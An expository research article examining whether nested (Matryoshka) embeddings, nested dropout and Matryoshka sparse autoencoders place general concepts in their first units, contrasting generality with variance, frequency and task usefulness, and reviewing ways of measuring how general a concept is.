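# Do the First Units of a Nested Representation Encode the Most General Concepts?

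## What the claim says and how units come to be ranked

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into a list of numbers called a representation, which other programs use to search, to classify or to rebuild the input. The order of the numbers in an ordinary representation carries no meaning, so an engineer could shuffle them, adjust the next layer to match, and get the same behaviour. In a nested representation the order matters, because training requires the first few numbers to be usable on their own, then a longer stretch from the start, and so on up to the full list. After training, an engineer can therefore keep only the first part of the list to save memory and search time, and still have a working representation.

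Each position in the list is a unit, which, depending on the system, may be one dimension of an embedding (a representation that places similar inputs close together), one entry of a learned dictionary, or one token of an image code. The first *k* units form a prefix. A unit's rank is its place in the order that this kind of training imposes.

A common reading is that this order runs from general to specific, so the earliest units would hold concepts that cover many cases, such as "animal", and later units would add "dog" and then "spaniel". Kusupati, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Matryoshka Representation Learning*, which named nested embeddings after the Russian dolls, wrote that their representation "naturally captures the underlying hierarchy of the class labels". Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, made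 a similar claim about dictionaries of concepts extracted from a language model, writing that "the smaller dictionaries learn general concepts" and that the larger ones learn more specific concepts. More recently, *Peeling the Matryoshka* (2026) claimed that the prefixes of standard retrieval embeddings track depth in a concept taxonomy, although nobody trained the embeddings on one.

Explanations other than generality could account for the same order. The first units may capture the directions in which the data vary most. In a dictionary, they may be the entries that fire on the largest share of inputs, and Bussmann and colleagues found that early entries activate more often than late ones. In an image code, they may carry the low spatial frequencies, meaning the blurred layout of light and dark, with edges and texture following later. Looking at examples will rarely show which explanation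 is right, because general concepts also tend to be frequent. Every dog is an animal, so "animal" applies at least as often as "dog", and a first unit that responds to animals fits the generality and frequency explanations equally well.

### The nested objective

Methods for training nested representations share one general loss. Let $z$ be a representation with $d$ units and $z_{1:k}$ its prefix of length $k$. The designer chooses a set $M$ of prefix lengths, a weight $w_k \ge 0$ for each length, and a head $h_k$, a small function that turns the prefix into an output that training can score. The nested objective is

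$$L = \sum_{k \in M} w_k \; \ell\big(h_k(z_{1:k}),\, y\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is an ordinary loss and $y$ is the target, which can be a class label, a matching document, or the input itself. *MIPIC* (Phung, Vu and colleagues, 2026) writes the objective for sentence embeddings in almost this form and describes equal weights as a common choice.

No term in the sum compares one unit with another. The order comes from the number of terms that each unit enters. Unit $j$ belongs to every prefix of length $j$ or more, so the total weight on it is

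$$W_j = \sum_{k \in M,\; k \ge j} w_k$$

which can only fall, or stay level, as $j$ grows. Talukder, Chlenski and Pe'er (2026), in *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning*, call this the cumulative weight. A toy case shows the effect. Take two units, prefix lengths 1 and 2, and equal weights, and suppose that one piece of information lowers the loss by 5 and another by 1, independently of each other. With the larger piece in first place the two losses fall by 5 and by 6, or 11 in all. With the smaller piece first they fall by 1 and by 6, or 7 in all. Training that lowers the total therefore tends to put the piece that helps most at the front.

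The oldest method here is nested dropout. *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout* (Rippel, Gelbart and Adams, 2014) applied it to autoencoders, which are networks that compress an input into a code and rebuild the input from it. Each training step drew a cut-off $b$ at random, deleted every unit after it, and measured the squared error of the reconstruction from the remaining units. Averaged over many draws, this error is the nested objective in which $M$ contains every length and $w_b$ is the probability of drawing $b$. The paper used a geometric distribution, $p(b) = \rho^{b-1}(1-\rho)$, so unit $j$ is kept with probability $\rho^{j-1}$.

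That probability falls fast. At $\rho = 0.9$, the hundredth unit takes part in about three draws out of 100,000, so it learns extremely slowly. Rippel and colleagues therefore froze each unit in turn as it converged, which let training reach the later ones. In one such network, trained on small colour photographs, the filters became finer as the index rose, which fits the spatial-frequency reading.

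Because every cut-off has some chance of occurring, each unit carries strictly more weight than the next, and the order is strict. With a linear decoder whose columns are orthonormal, the ordered units are exactly the principal components of the data. If the distribution skips some cut-off $b$, then units $b$ and $b+1$ always survive or vanish together, and the objective does not order them. (The paper's prose names the pair as $b$ and $b-1$, but its own formula gives $b$ and $b+1$.)

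Kusupati and colleagues trained Matryoshka embeddings using roughly $\log d$ prefix lengths instead of all $d$, and computed the loss at every one of these lengths in each training step. For an image classifier with 2,048 units, they used nine lengths, doubling from 8 to 2,048, and gave each loss a weight of 1. The loss was cross-entropy over the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Cross-entropy is low when the classifier gives the correct class a high probability. Each prefix had its own linear classifier or, in a variant that saves memory, used the first columns of a shared one.

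For image–text pairs, they used a contrastive loss instead, which is lower when matching items are closer together than mismatched ones. Search systems commonly use this contrastive form. For example, *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (2025) describes a system that averages one such loss, InfoNCE, over the prefixes of its embeddings.

### Sparse autoencoders and their nested form

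The third method applies nesting to a tool for studying language models from the inside. A language model passes each token (a word or a piece of one) through many layers as a vector of activations, and the single entries of that vector often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction will match one concept. It has two parts:

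$$f(x) = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}} x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}} f(x) + b^{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder maps the activation vector $x$ to a much longer vector $f(x)$, whose entries are the latents. The function $\sigma$ keeps them non-negative and sets most of them to zero. The decoder multiplies each active latent by its own direction and adds up the results to produce $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$. Training lowers the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ while holding down the number of active latents, either through a penalty or a fixed limit. Bussmann and colleagues use a limit called BatchTopK, which keeps only the $B \times K$ largest activations in a batch of $B$ tokens. A token therefore has $K$ active latents on average, but may have more or fewer.

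Researchers turned to nesting because of a side effect of sparsity called absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire on cases that a more specific latent covers. Suppose one latent fires on all female names and the dictionary is large enough to have a separate latent for "Lily". Training for sparsity can then build "female" into the direction for "Lily", so that the general latent doesn't fire on that name and one fewer latent is active. If training sometimes requires reconstructing the input without the "Lily" latent, the general latent has to cover "Lily" as well.

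The Matryoshka SAE does this by summing reconstruction errors over prefixes of the dictionary:

$$L(x) = \sum_{m \in M} \big\| x - \hat{x}^{(m)} \big\|^2 + \alpha L_{\text{aux}}$$

where $\hat{x}^{(m)}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $L_{\text{aux}}$ is an auxiliary term that ordinary SAEs also use. For Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents with prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536, all with equal weight. Their code applies the sparsity budget once, to the whole dictionary, before it cuts the prefixes. Early and late latents therefore compete for the same places, and the early ones win most of them: in a dictionary of 36,864 latents, the first 2,304 supplied on average 22 of the 32 active latents per token.

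The loss weights affect how much pressure nesting puts on the early units, so two models called "Matryoshka" can differ in this respect. Bussmann and colleagues tried weighting each loss by the number of latents that its prefix added, so that prefixes of 25%, 50% and 100% of the dictionary received weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 instead of a third each. The language model then performed better when run on the reconstructed activations, about as well as with an ordinary SAE, but absorption got worse. An SAE without nesting is the limiting case in which the full dictionary carries all the weight.

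They can also differ in how training picks the prefixes. *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, a research post by Noa Nabeshima, describes a version with ten prefixes per batch. One is always the whole dictionary, and the lengths of the others are drawn from a truncated Pareto distribution, which favours short prefixes but occasionally gives long ones. Bussmann and colleagues compared random and fixed lengths on dictionaries of about 16,000 latents and found similar results, though random lengths scored slightly lower on some measures. They used fixed lengths for their main experiment.

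### Useful for what?

The general formula does not specify the loss $\ell$, which determines what counts as helpful. Nested dropout and Matryoshka SAEs score a prefix by how well it rebuilds the input, so a unit ranks early by reducing reconstruction error. Matryoshka embeddings score a prefix only by how well it picks the right class or document. The overall brightness of a photograph accounts for much of the variation among its pixels, so a reconstruction code would represent it in an early unit. But brightness does little to tell one breed of dog from another, so a classifier trained on breeds could drop it.

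Talukder and colleagues centre their analysis on the claim that the nested objective orders units by their usefulness for the task, not by the variance they reconstruct, and that the same architecture with a different loss learns a different set of axes. They tested this on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, by comparing a nested classifier with one trained using a penalty that was larger for later units and did not depend on the labels. For each unit they measured its average size and how well it could separate the digits on its own. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.956 under the nested objective and 0.850 under the penalty. The gap is modest and comes from one small, easy data set. The argument from the formula is stronger than the experimental evidence, because the nested objective can favour one piece of content over another only through the task loss.

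The variance reading therefore does not carry over from reconstruction codes to embeddings without further argument. The first units of an embedding may instead encode what is most useful for the training task, though this may well coincide with what is most general. If "animal" appears early in a network trained only on narrow classes, it is there because knowing that something is an animal helped predict the class, and different labels could have put something else first.

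The most useful information also may not reach the front at all. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SpecMRL*, a modified training method for text embeddings, point out that the doll metaphor in Matryoshka Representation Learning (MRL) suggests that more informative features come first, yet "MRL does not explicitly ensure such an ordering". Phung and colleagues likewise hold that existing versions of the method don't specify how information should be arranged inside the embedding. *TESSERA v2* (2026), on models of Earth-observation data, makes a similar point about a self-supervised nested loss, which works without labels. The construction specifies "only that early ones receive more gradient" (the signal that adjusts the network in training).

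These remarks are consistent with the proofs by Rippel and colleagues and by Talukder and colleagues, which derive a definite order for the best possible solution in simple, mostly linear networks with a loss at every prefix length. A deep network with a handful of prefixes has no such guarantee, and its training may not reach the best solution.

Chen and colleagues offer some evidence that in practice it does not. They had the network learn a rotation of the embedding, sorted the new axes by importance, and kept only the first ones. With a small Qwen3 model and vectors cut to a sixteenth of their length, the average score on MTEB, a collection of text-embedding tasks, rose from 54.73 with standard training to 58.53 with their method. At full length the two methods tied. Part of the gain may come from the large extra matrix that their method trains, but the score was still 57.80 with the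 smallest such matrix, so standard training had apparently left useful information out of the first units.

### Blocks and the limits of rank

When $M$ contains only a few lengths, the cumulative weight $W_j$ falls in steps. In Kusupati and colleagues' image classifier, units 1 to 8 enter all nine losses, units 9 to 16 enter eight, and units 1,025 to 2,048 enter only one. The units between two neighbouring prefix lengths form a block. The objective ranks the blocks but does not order the units within a block.

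In an embedding the point goes further, because single units inside a block do not even have a fixed identity. Take units 9 to 16 and write their values as a vector $u$. Every prefix in training contains either all eight of them or none. Now replace $u$ by $Qu$, where $Q$ is a rotation in eight dimensions, and in each linear classifier that reads the block replace the relevant columns $V$ by $VQ^{\top}$. Since

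$$VQ^{\top} Q u = V u$$

every output stays the same, and so does every loss. Yet the new unit 9 is a mixture of the old units 9 to 16. With a contrastive loss the classifiers drop out of the argument: rotating the block in all embeddings alike leaves their lengths and inner products unchanged at every trained prefix.

Talukder and colleagues describe the same freedom. When the loss is applied at only a few fixed prefix lengths, the units within each block can be rotated arbitrarily. Applying it at every length leaves only the sign of each unit undetermined. *TESSERA v2* gives the corresponding result for its self-supervised loss. The argument assumes that the network can produce the rotated representation, as it can when its last layer is linear. A final nonlinearity, a penalty on individual units or a quirk of the optimiser may still favour some axes over others, but nesting does not cause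 this.

Kusupati and colleagues report that accuracy also rises smoothly at lengths they never trained, such as those between 512 and 1,024 units. This does not show that there is a finer order inside the blocks, because a block with its information spread evenly over all its units would produce the same smooth rise, with each further unit adding a little.

In SAEs, by contrast, sparsity rules out most rotations. Mixing the latents of a block would turn a few active latents into many and make some of them negative. An individual latent can therefore represent a particular concept, but its index within the block is still arbitrary. In the 65,536-latent dictionary of Bussmann and colleagues, swapping latent 7 with latent 2,000 leaves every term of the loss unchanged, because both belong to the first block.

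| Method | Prefix lengths | Distinct ranks | Freedom that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested dropout (Rippel and colleagues) | every length, by random draw | one per unit | signs only, if the decoder is linear and orthonormal |
| Matryoshka embedding (Kusupati and colleagues) | 8, 16, … 2,048 | 9 for 2,048 units | any rotation within a block |
| Matryoshka SAE, fixed prefixes (Bussmann and colleagues) | 2,048 to 65,536 in five steps | 5 for 65,536 latents | any reordering within a block |
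| Matryoshka SAE, random prefixes (*Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*) | ten per batch | one per latent in principle | neighbours almost tied |

A test of the generality claim has to rank units by block, because units within a block have no order. For a Matryoshka embedding, the claim has to concern the first eight units as a group, compared with later blocks; it makes little sense to say that unit 3 holds "animal". A correlation between unit index and generality over all 2,048 units would treat the last 1,024 as ordered, although they share a single rank. In an SAE, the latents can be examined individually, but each should receive the rank of its block.

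Random prefixes blur the boundaries between blocks but don't produce a sharp order. Two neighbouring latents are weighted differently only when a prefix happens to end exactly between them, which is rare, and Nabeshima suspects that absorption can survive between such neighbours. Nabeshima also sorted the latents at every batch, moving those with larger squared activations, weighted by the norm of their decoder directions, towards the front. Rank therefore partly reflects the sorting rule, and it would be unsurprising if the early latents contributed most to reconstruction. Nabeshima later withdrew an informal judgement that the sorting helped, and a comment under *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, the forum version of the Bussmann paper, reports that a dictionary trained without sorting did about as well on reconstruction and sparsity.

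## Deciding what counts as a general concept

Researchers measure how general a concept is in several ways, and the measures often disagree. Some of them actually measure how frequent the concept is. If a test of a nested representation uses one of these and finds that the early units encode general concepts, the result is equally consistent with those units encoding frequent concepts.

### Set inclusion and taxonomy depth

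The strictest measure counts concept A as more general than concept B if every B is an A and some As are not Bs. *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976), a study of how people sort everyday objects, defines abstraction in this way, so a category that includes more within its taxonomy has a higher level. A researcher can apply the measure by checking, in a taxonomy or a set of labelled inputs, that every case of B is also a case of A.

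Inclusion can only rank concepts on the same branch of a hierarchy. Neither "dog" nor "reptile" includes the other, so inclusion doesn't make either more general. Counting the cases each concept covers would rank them, but the result depends on what counts as a case. Counting species makes "beetle" more general than "dog", because biologists have named several hundred thousand species of beetle and all dogs belong to one. Counting mentions in everyday English reverses the order, because dogs are mentioned far more often.

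A property can also include a narrower one even if its members have nothing else in common. "Starts with E" covers "elephant", "economy" and "eleven", and it includes the narrower property "starts with EL". It is broad, but it describes spelling, is not abstract and has no place in a taxonomy of things. This matters in practice because researchers test sparse dictionaries on first-letter features.

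Taxonomy depth, the number of is-a steps from the root, gives every concept a number that can be compared across branches. The usual source is WordNet, a Princeton University database that groups English words into concepts and links each concept to more general ones. Depth misleads because the steps are unequal. *Using Information Content to Evaluate Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy* (Resnik, 1995) points out that one WordNet link covers the short distance from "rabbit ears" to "television antenna", while another covers the long distance from "phytoplankton" to "living thing". Lexicographers have also divided some areas, such as biology, much more finely than others, and a concept may sit deep only for that reason.

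A concept's distance from the root also doesn't measure how much lies below it. Two leaves, or concepts with nothing beneath them, can lie at very different depths. Bolognesi, Burgers and Caselli (2020), in *On abstraction*, therefore designed scores that combine a concept's distance from the root with its distance to the leaves. Depth hardly works for verbs, so Schulte im Walde and Frassinelli (2022), in *Distributional Measures of Semantic Abstraction*, restricted their analysis of levels to nouns. They explain that many WordNet verbs have no parent and that the top of the verb hierarchy connects poorly to the rest.

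### Abstract is not the same as general

"Abstract" can mean either less specific or less concrete. *Beyond concreteness* (2025) gives an example of each: "animal" is less specific than "fish", and "beauty" is less concrete than "necklace". Bolognesi and Caselli (2023) write in *Specificity ratings for Italian data* that computer scientists usually use "abstraction" in the first sense, to mean inclusiveness, while cognitive scientists usually use it in the second, to mean distance from perception. The claim about nested representations concerns inclusiveness.

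The large collections of human ratings mostly measure concreteness, which is different from generality. In the set that Schulte im Walde and Frassinelli used, at least 25 people scored each word from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete) according to how directly the senses can experience its meaning. "Banana" received 5.0 and "glory" 1.45. "Justice" is abstract by this standard, but it doesn't cover an especially broad range of cases. "Furniture" is a general term for tables, lamps and couches, all of which people can touch. A more specific term also isn't always more concrete, since "restorative justice" is no easier to see or touch than "justice".

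More concrete words tend to be more specific. Bolognesi and colleagues compared concreteness ratings with WordNet position for more than 13,000 nouns and found only a moderate correlation. In an older collection cited by Schulte im Walde and Frassinelli, people rated 329 nouns for both properties, and the correlation was 0.626. The two ratings therefore share only about 39% of their variance, which makes an abstractness rating a poor substitute for a measure of generality.

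Researchers can instead ask people about specificity directly. In *Specificity ratings for English data*, Ravelli, Bolognesi and Caselli (2024) showed raters four words at a time and asked for the most specific and the most generic. In the practice item, "muffin" was the most specific and "object" the most generic. The study covered about a thousand words in 2,068 groups of four, each with at least ten valid responses. Because they grouped the words at random, raters often had to compare words from different branches, which can't be done using set inclusion.

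These ratings are still given to words, and one word can have several meanings. Ravelli and colleagues give the example of "field", which is concrete when it means a field of tomatoes and abstract when it means a field of research. They also report that in the earlier Italian data, more specific words tended to be less frequent and less familiar, so specificity ratings contain some information about word frequency even though raters were not asked about it.

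### The logical tie with frequency

If every B is an A, as every dog is an animal, then

$$p(B) \le p(A)$$

where $p$ is the share of inputs in which the concept occurs. The two are equal only if every A in the data happens to be a B, as in a photo collection whose only animals are dogs. Rosch and colleagues use the same reasoning in a footnote to explain why they can't score categories by simple probability: the most inclusive category would always win.

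Within one branch, a general concept is therefore always at least as frequent as the more specific concepts beneath it, so even a thousand parent–child pairs with the general concept in the earlier block would not show whether generality or frequency explains the order. (Units' firing rates may not follow this rule, because a unit that detects its concept badly, such as a general latent that has suffered absorption, can fire less often than the concept occurs.) Concepts on different branches have no such constraint, so a broad but rare concept can be compared with a narrow but common one.

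The inequality also does not apply to word frequencies. People write "dog" more often than "mammal", although every dog is a mammal, because they seldom use the general word when a more familiar one will do. Measuring how often the concept of a mammal occurs therefore requires counting "dog", "spaniel" and "cat" as mentions of mammals too.

Resnik's information content does this. It is

$$IC(c) = -\log p(c), \qquad p(c) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{w \,\in\, \text{words}(c)} \text{count}(w)$$

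where words($c$) contains the word for the concept $c$ and the words for everything below it, and $N$ is the number of nouns counted. An occurrence of "dime" thus counts towards "dime", "coin" and every concept above them. The rarer the concept, the higher its information content, and a root that covers everything has an information content of zero.

This example uses a small taxonomy with invented counts totaling 1,024 and base-2 logarithms. "Mammal" and "reptile" are directly under "animal". "Dog" and "cat" are under "mammal", "spaniel" is under "dog", and "snake" is under "reptile".

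| Concept | Depth | Count of its own word | Count of its whole extension | −log p, own word | −log p, extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 0 | 192 | 1,024 | 2.42 | 0 |
| mammal | 1 | 32 | 768 | 5.00 | 0.42 |
| reptile | 1 | 16 | 64 | 6.00 | 4.00 |
| dog | 2 | 448 | 512 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| cat | 2 | 224 | 224 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| snake | 2 | 48 | 48 | 4.42 | 4.42 |
| spaniel | 3 | 64 | 64 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

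If only uses of each concept's own word are counted, "dog" looks like the most general concept in the taxonomy, and even "spaniel" looks more general than "mammal". Counting everything that falls under each concept puts every branch in the right order, such as "animal", "mammal", "dog", "spaniel". Across branches, however, the ranking doesn't match depth in the taxonomy. "Reptile" is one step from the root and "spaniel" is three, yet they have the same information content, and "dog" comes out as much more general than "reptile".

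Resnik estimated the counts from a million-word corpus of American English and a version of WordNet with about 50,000 concepts. The corpus didn't label word senses, so each noun counted towards every concept that could contain it. "Horse" is also slang for heroin, so the method treated it as a narcotic and rated "tobacco" as closer to "horse" than to "alcohol".

His experiment tested similarity between words, not generality. Information content scores correlated at 0.79 with human judgements on 28 pairs of nouns, compared with 0.66 for counting links and about 0.90 for a new group of people doing the same task. But another measure, based on the logarithm of the path length, did better than information content on the same task and worse on a larger set of pairs. The experiment is weak evidence that corpus counts improve on depth.

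A more basic problem for judging nested representations is that information content can't distinguish an explanation based on generality from one based on frequency. It is a transformation of frequency, so ranking concepts by it gives exactly the same order as ranking them by how often they occur. It works well as a measure of extension frequency if generality is measured another way, such as by depth or a count of narrower kinds.

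### The range of contexts, and a stubborn baseline

A fourth approach, which needs no taxonomy, comes from distributional semantics. This field studies a word's meaning through its contexts, representing the word by counts of the words around it. If "animal" can appear wherever "dog" can, and in other contexts too, then the more general word should have the wider range of contexts.

One version measures how far the contexts of one word fall inside those of another. Suppose that "dog" occurs ten times in a sample, eight of them with verbs that also occur with "animal", and that "animal" occurs twenty times, twelve of them with verbs that also occur with "dog". The shares are 0.8 and 0.6, so "dog" fits inside "animal" better than the reverse and should be the more specific word. A second version uses entropy, which is high when a word spreads its occurrences evenly over many contexts:

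$$H(w) = -\sum_c p(c \mid w) \, \log_2 p(c \mid w)$$

where $p(c \mid w)$ is the share of context $c$ among all the contexts of word $w$.

Researchers test such measures by using them to pick the more general noun in pairs from WordNet. Guessing would be right half the time. The obvious baseline is to pick the more common word, and more elaborate measures have had great trouble beating it. In *Characterising Measures of Lexical Distributional Similarity* (2004), Weeds, Weir and McCarthy compared context overlap with word frequency on 20,415 pairs. Overlap correctly identified the more general noun in 71% of pairs, and frequency did so in 70%.

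Herbelot and Ganesalingam (2013), in *Measuring semantic content in distributional vectors*, expected a specific word to pull its contexts further away from the average of the language. They measured that distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_c p(c \mid w) \, \ln \frac{p(c \mid w)}{p(c)}$$

which is zero when the word has no effect on what appears around it. On 1,279 pairs the divergence was right for 79.4%, and the frequency of the word itself for 80.8%, a difference that was not significant. This frequency measure uses the word's own count, as in the "own word" column of the table above, so even the cruder of the two counts was hard to beat.

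Their errors show why context is an imperfect guide to generality. "Beverage" includes beer, but people use the word in only a few settings, near "food", "wine" and "coffee", so its contexts are narrower than the range of drinks it covers. Frequency misranks other words. In the British National Corpus, "time" is more common than "thing", though "thing" is surely less precise.

A later paper, *More than just Frequency?* (Bott, Schlechtweg and Schulte im Walde, 2021), suggests that several context measures succeed mainly because they follow frequency. The comparison covered 106,397 pairs from WordNet and excluded easy compound pairs such as "dog" and "lapdog". Choosing the more common word as the more general one was right for 73.19% of pairs, while the best of the four context measures reached 72.97%. Frequency therefore failed to identify the more general word in about a quarter of the pairs.

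Bott and colleagues then sorted the pairs by the gap between the two word frequencies and divided them into ten equal groups. In the first seven groups, where the general word was always more common, frequency and three of the context measures identified the general word almost perfectly. In the last two, where the specific word was more common, all four were mostly wrong. This happens because a word that occurs more often has more chances to appear in new contexts, so its range looks wider even if its meaning is not. Schulte im Walde and Frassinelli found a correlation of 0.964 between entropy and frequency for the nouns in a web corpus of about ten billion words.

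The fourth context measure, SLQS, gave different results. *Chasing Hypernyms in Vector Spaces with Entropy* (Santus, Lenci and colleagues, 2014) introduced it and reported that it outperformed other measures of the time. (A hypernym is the more general word of a pair.) In the version that Bott and colleagues tested, SLQS finds the 50 contexts most strongly associated with a word and takes the median of their entropies. The idea is that general words tend to appear with other general words. For example, "animal" appears with "move", while "horse" appears with the more specific "gallop". SLQS was right for only 65.05% of the WordNet pairs, but it did better than frequency in the groups where the specific word was more common. On BLESS, a smaller set of concrete nouns, it scored 71.80%, against 62.30% for frequency. It seems to measure something other than frequency, though less reliably. On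 the related task of telling general–specific pairs from pairs with other relations, *Hypernyms under Siege* (Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg, 2016) likewise found that no single measure did consistently well.

Frequency is a strong baseline for identifying the more general of two nouns, but it doesn't help identify the more abstract one. Schulte im Walde and Frassinelli found that it picked the more general noun 73% of the time. In pairs of one very abstract and one very concrete word, it picked the abstract one 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. A measure of how closely a word resembles its strongest contexts was right 79% of the time for abstractness but barely beat chance for generality.

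The same difficulty arises for a unit in a network. An engineer could score a unit by the variety of inputs on which it fires, but units that fire more often usually fire on a wider variety of inputs, so the score means little until the engineer compares it with firing frequency alone.

### The basic level

All these measures put generality on a scale with the root at one end, but Rosch and colleagues found that people favour a level in the middle, called the basic level. They chose nine taxonomies with three levels each, such as "furniture", "chair" and "kitchen chair", and asked students to list the attributes of each object. They kept the attributes that at least six of twenty students named, and seven judges then corrected the lists. "Furniture" ended up with no attributes. "Table", "lamp" and "chair" averaged 7.0, and their subtypes averaged only slightly more, at 7.8, because most of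 what people know about a kitchen chair is true of chairs in general.

For living things, the basic level was more general than the researchers had expected. "Bird" had 14 attributes and kinds of bird such as "eagle" had an average of 16.0, so "bird" was at the same level as "chair", not "furniture". Rosch and colleagues leave open whether the basic level for an expert on fish would be more specific, at "trout" or "salmon". They also excluded "animal" from the study because people commonly use the word to mean "mammal", so even a familiar taxonomy may not match ordinary usage.

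The basic level complicates the phrase "most general first" for nested representations. A network that learns "chair" and "bird" before "furniture" and "living thing" has started in the middle of the hierarchy, although these concepts are more general than "kitchen chair" and "eagle". A unit may also capture this level for reasons unrelated to generality. Members of a basic category share many attributes, and attributes that vary together tend to produce directions of high variance. People can also recognise a basic category from the average of its members' shapes. This average is a blurred outline, so in images a unit for "chair" might be hard to distinguish from a unit for low spatial frequencies.

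| Measure | How to compute it | Where it misleads | Rival it is most easily confused with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set inclusion | Check that every B is an A | Cannot compare branches; counts "starts with E" as broad | Firing frequency, which always agrees within a branch |
| Taxonomy depth | Count is-a steps from the root | Steps are unequal, and some areas are denser | Firing frequency, since each step up can only add cases |
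| Information content | −log of the share of occurrences in the whole extension | Depends on the corpus and on word senses | Firing frequency, to which it is equivalent |
| Own-word frequency | Count the word for the concept | Ranks "dog" above "mammal" | Frequency of single words |
| Range of contexts | Overlap or entropy of surrounding words | Common words look broad; "beverage" looks narrow | Firing frequency |
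| Specificity ratings | Ask people for the most and least specific of several words | Depend on which sense raters have in mind | Word frequency and familiarity |
| Abstractness ratings | Ask people how far the senses can perceive the meaning | "Justice" scores as abstract without being broad | In images, low spatial frequency, since both involve little visible detail |
| Basic level | Count the attributes that members share | Favours the middle of the hierarchy and may shift with expertise | Variance; in images, low spatial frequency |

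## Working out which unit a nested objective puts first

A nested loss contains no term for generality. General concepts end up in the first units only if they lower the loss more than specific ones do, which depends on the data. In small models, we can calculate the best arrangement exactly, which gives a prediction to compare with trained networks.

### Linear autoencoders rank by variance

Let $\ell_k$ be the loss from the first $k$ units and $\ell_0$ the loss with no units at all. The gain from unit $j$ is $\Delta_j = \ell_{j-1} - \ell_j$, the amount by which the loss falls when unit $j$ joins the units before it. The nested objective then becomes

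$$L = W_1 \ell_0 - \sum_j W_j \Delta_j$$

where $W_j$ is the cumulative weight defined earlier. Rippel and colleagues derive this form for nested dropout, measuring gains as information about the input. In their version $W_j$ is the probability of keeping unit $j$. Since the weights fall, a large gain is worth most at the front. The gains are marginal, so a unit that repeats what earlier units already carry gains almost nothing, however much it varies.

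Their theorem on linear autoencoders shows that the best units are the principal components, in order of decreasing eigenvalue, if every prefix length can occur and the decoder's columns are orthonormal (perpendicular to one another and of length 1). Principal components are perpendicular directions chosen one after another so that each captures as much of the remaining variance as possible, and each one's eigenvalue is the variance along it.

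The proof uses an older result that the best linear reconstruction from $b$ units uses the space spanned by the first $b$ principal components. A plain autoencoder can describe that space with any set of axes, so its units have no order. But taking the components in order gives the best reconstruction at every length at once. Each length has some weight in the loss, so a solution that does worse at even one length has a higher total loss. Every optimum must therefore give the best possible reconstruction at every length. The best reconstructions from $b$ and $b-1$ units differ by the contribution of component $b$. In a linear decoder they also differ by the contribution of unit $b$, so the two contributions must be equal. Orthonormality fixes the scale of each unit, but its sign stays free, and components with equal eigenvalues can still mix.

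In this case $\Delta_j$ is the $j$-th eigenvalue, so units are ranked by variance. The same solution is optimal for every prefix, so the weights don't affect the optimum as long as they are all positive. With only a few prefix lengths, the first block spans the highest-variance components but doesn't separate them into individual units.

Bekasov and Murray (2020), in *Ordering Dimensions with Nested Dropout Normalizing Flows*, provide a small numerical check. A normalizing flow is a model that reversibly maps data to a code of the same length. They trained a flow consisting of a single linear map on three-dimensional data with variances of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The nested version had a mean squared error of 0.037 when the code was cut to one dimension and 0.003 when it was cut to two, matching principal component analysis (PCA) both times. Without nesting, the errors were 0.321 and 0.240. A second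 way of parameterising the map had a slightly higher error at two dimensions, 0.008.

Larger models may not reach this optimum. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) replaces the random cut-offs with their average, because random variation stops the original method from converging exactly. The paper reports that even the averaged version fails to find the ordered solution efficiently when there are many units. A trained network's units can therefore be out of variance order simply because training stopped too early.

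Variance also depends on scale. Recording a length in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by 10,000 and could move it to the front of the representation without changing how general it is.

### When broad distinctions have the most variance

The order by variance matches the order by generality when broad distinctions account for more variance than narrow ones. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) show that broad distinctions do account for more variance in a common kind of hierarchical data. They studied deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear functions between them. Each network receives an item, such as a canary, and learns to predict its properties, such as whether it can fly.

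The correlations between items and properties break down into modes, each linking a pattern across items to a pattern across properties. The strength of a mode is its singular value $s$. Starting from very small weights, the network learns a mode in a time of about

$$t = \frac{\tau}{s} \ln \frac{s}{\epsilon}$$

where $\tau$ sets the pace of learning and $\epsilon$ is the small initial strength of the mode. Stronger modes come first, so the network separates animals from plants before it separates birds from fish.

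This result is about when a network learns a distinction. An ordinary network's units aren't arranged in that order, because its internal representation can still rotate. But Saxe and colleagues also use a standard theorem that the $k$ strongest modes give the lowest squared error that any linear network with $k$ hidden units can reach. By the same argument as for the autoencoder, a nested objective with a loss at every length would put the strongest mode in the first unit, the next strongest in the second, and so on.

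Four items are enough to show the calculation. Take a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, and measure the similarity of two items by the average product of their property values. Let each item have a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.6 to its sibling (the other animal or the other plant) and 0.2 to its two cousins:

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 & 0.2 & 0.2 \\ 0.6 & 1 & 0.2 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 1 & 0.6 \\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

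The eigenvalues of this matrix are the squares of the singular values, up to a constant. Saxe and colleagues give a rule for finding them, which is to add up an item's similarities to its own category, itself included, and subtract its similarities to the sibling category. For animals against plants this gives $(1 + 0.6) - (0.2 + 0.2) = 1.2$. For canary against salmon, or oak against rose, it gives $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$. The component shared by all four items has an eigenvalue of 2.0, but PCA removes it by subtracting the average first. The first unit therefore encodes the difference between animals and plants, which accounts for 60% of the remaining variance.

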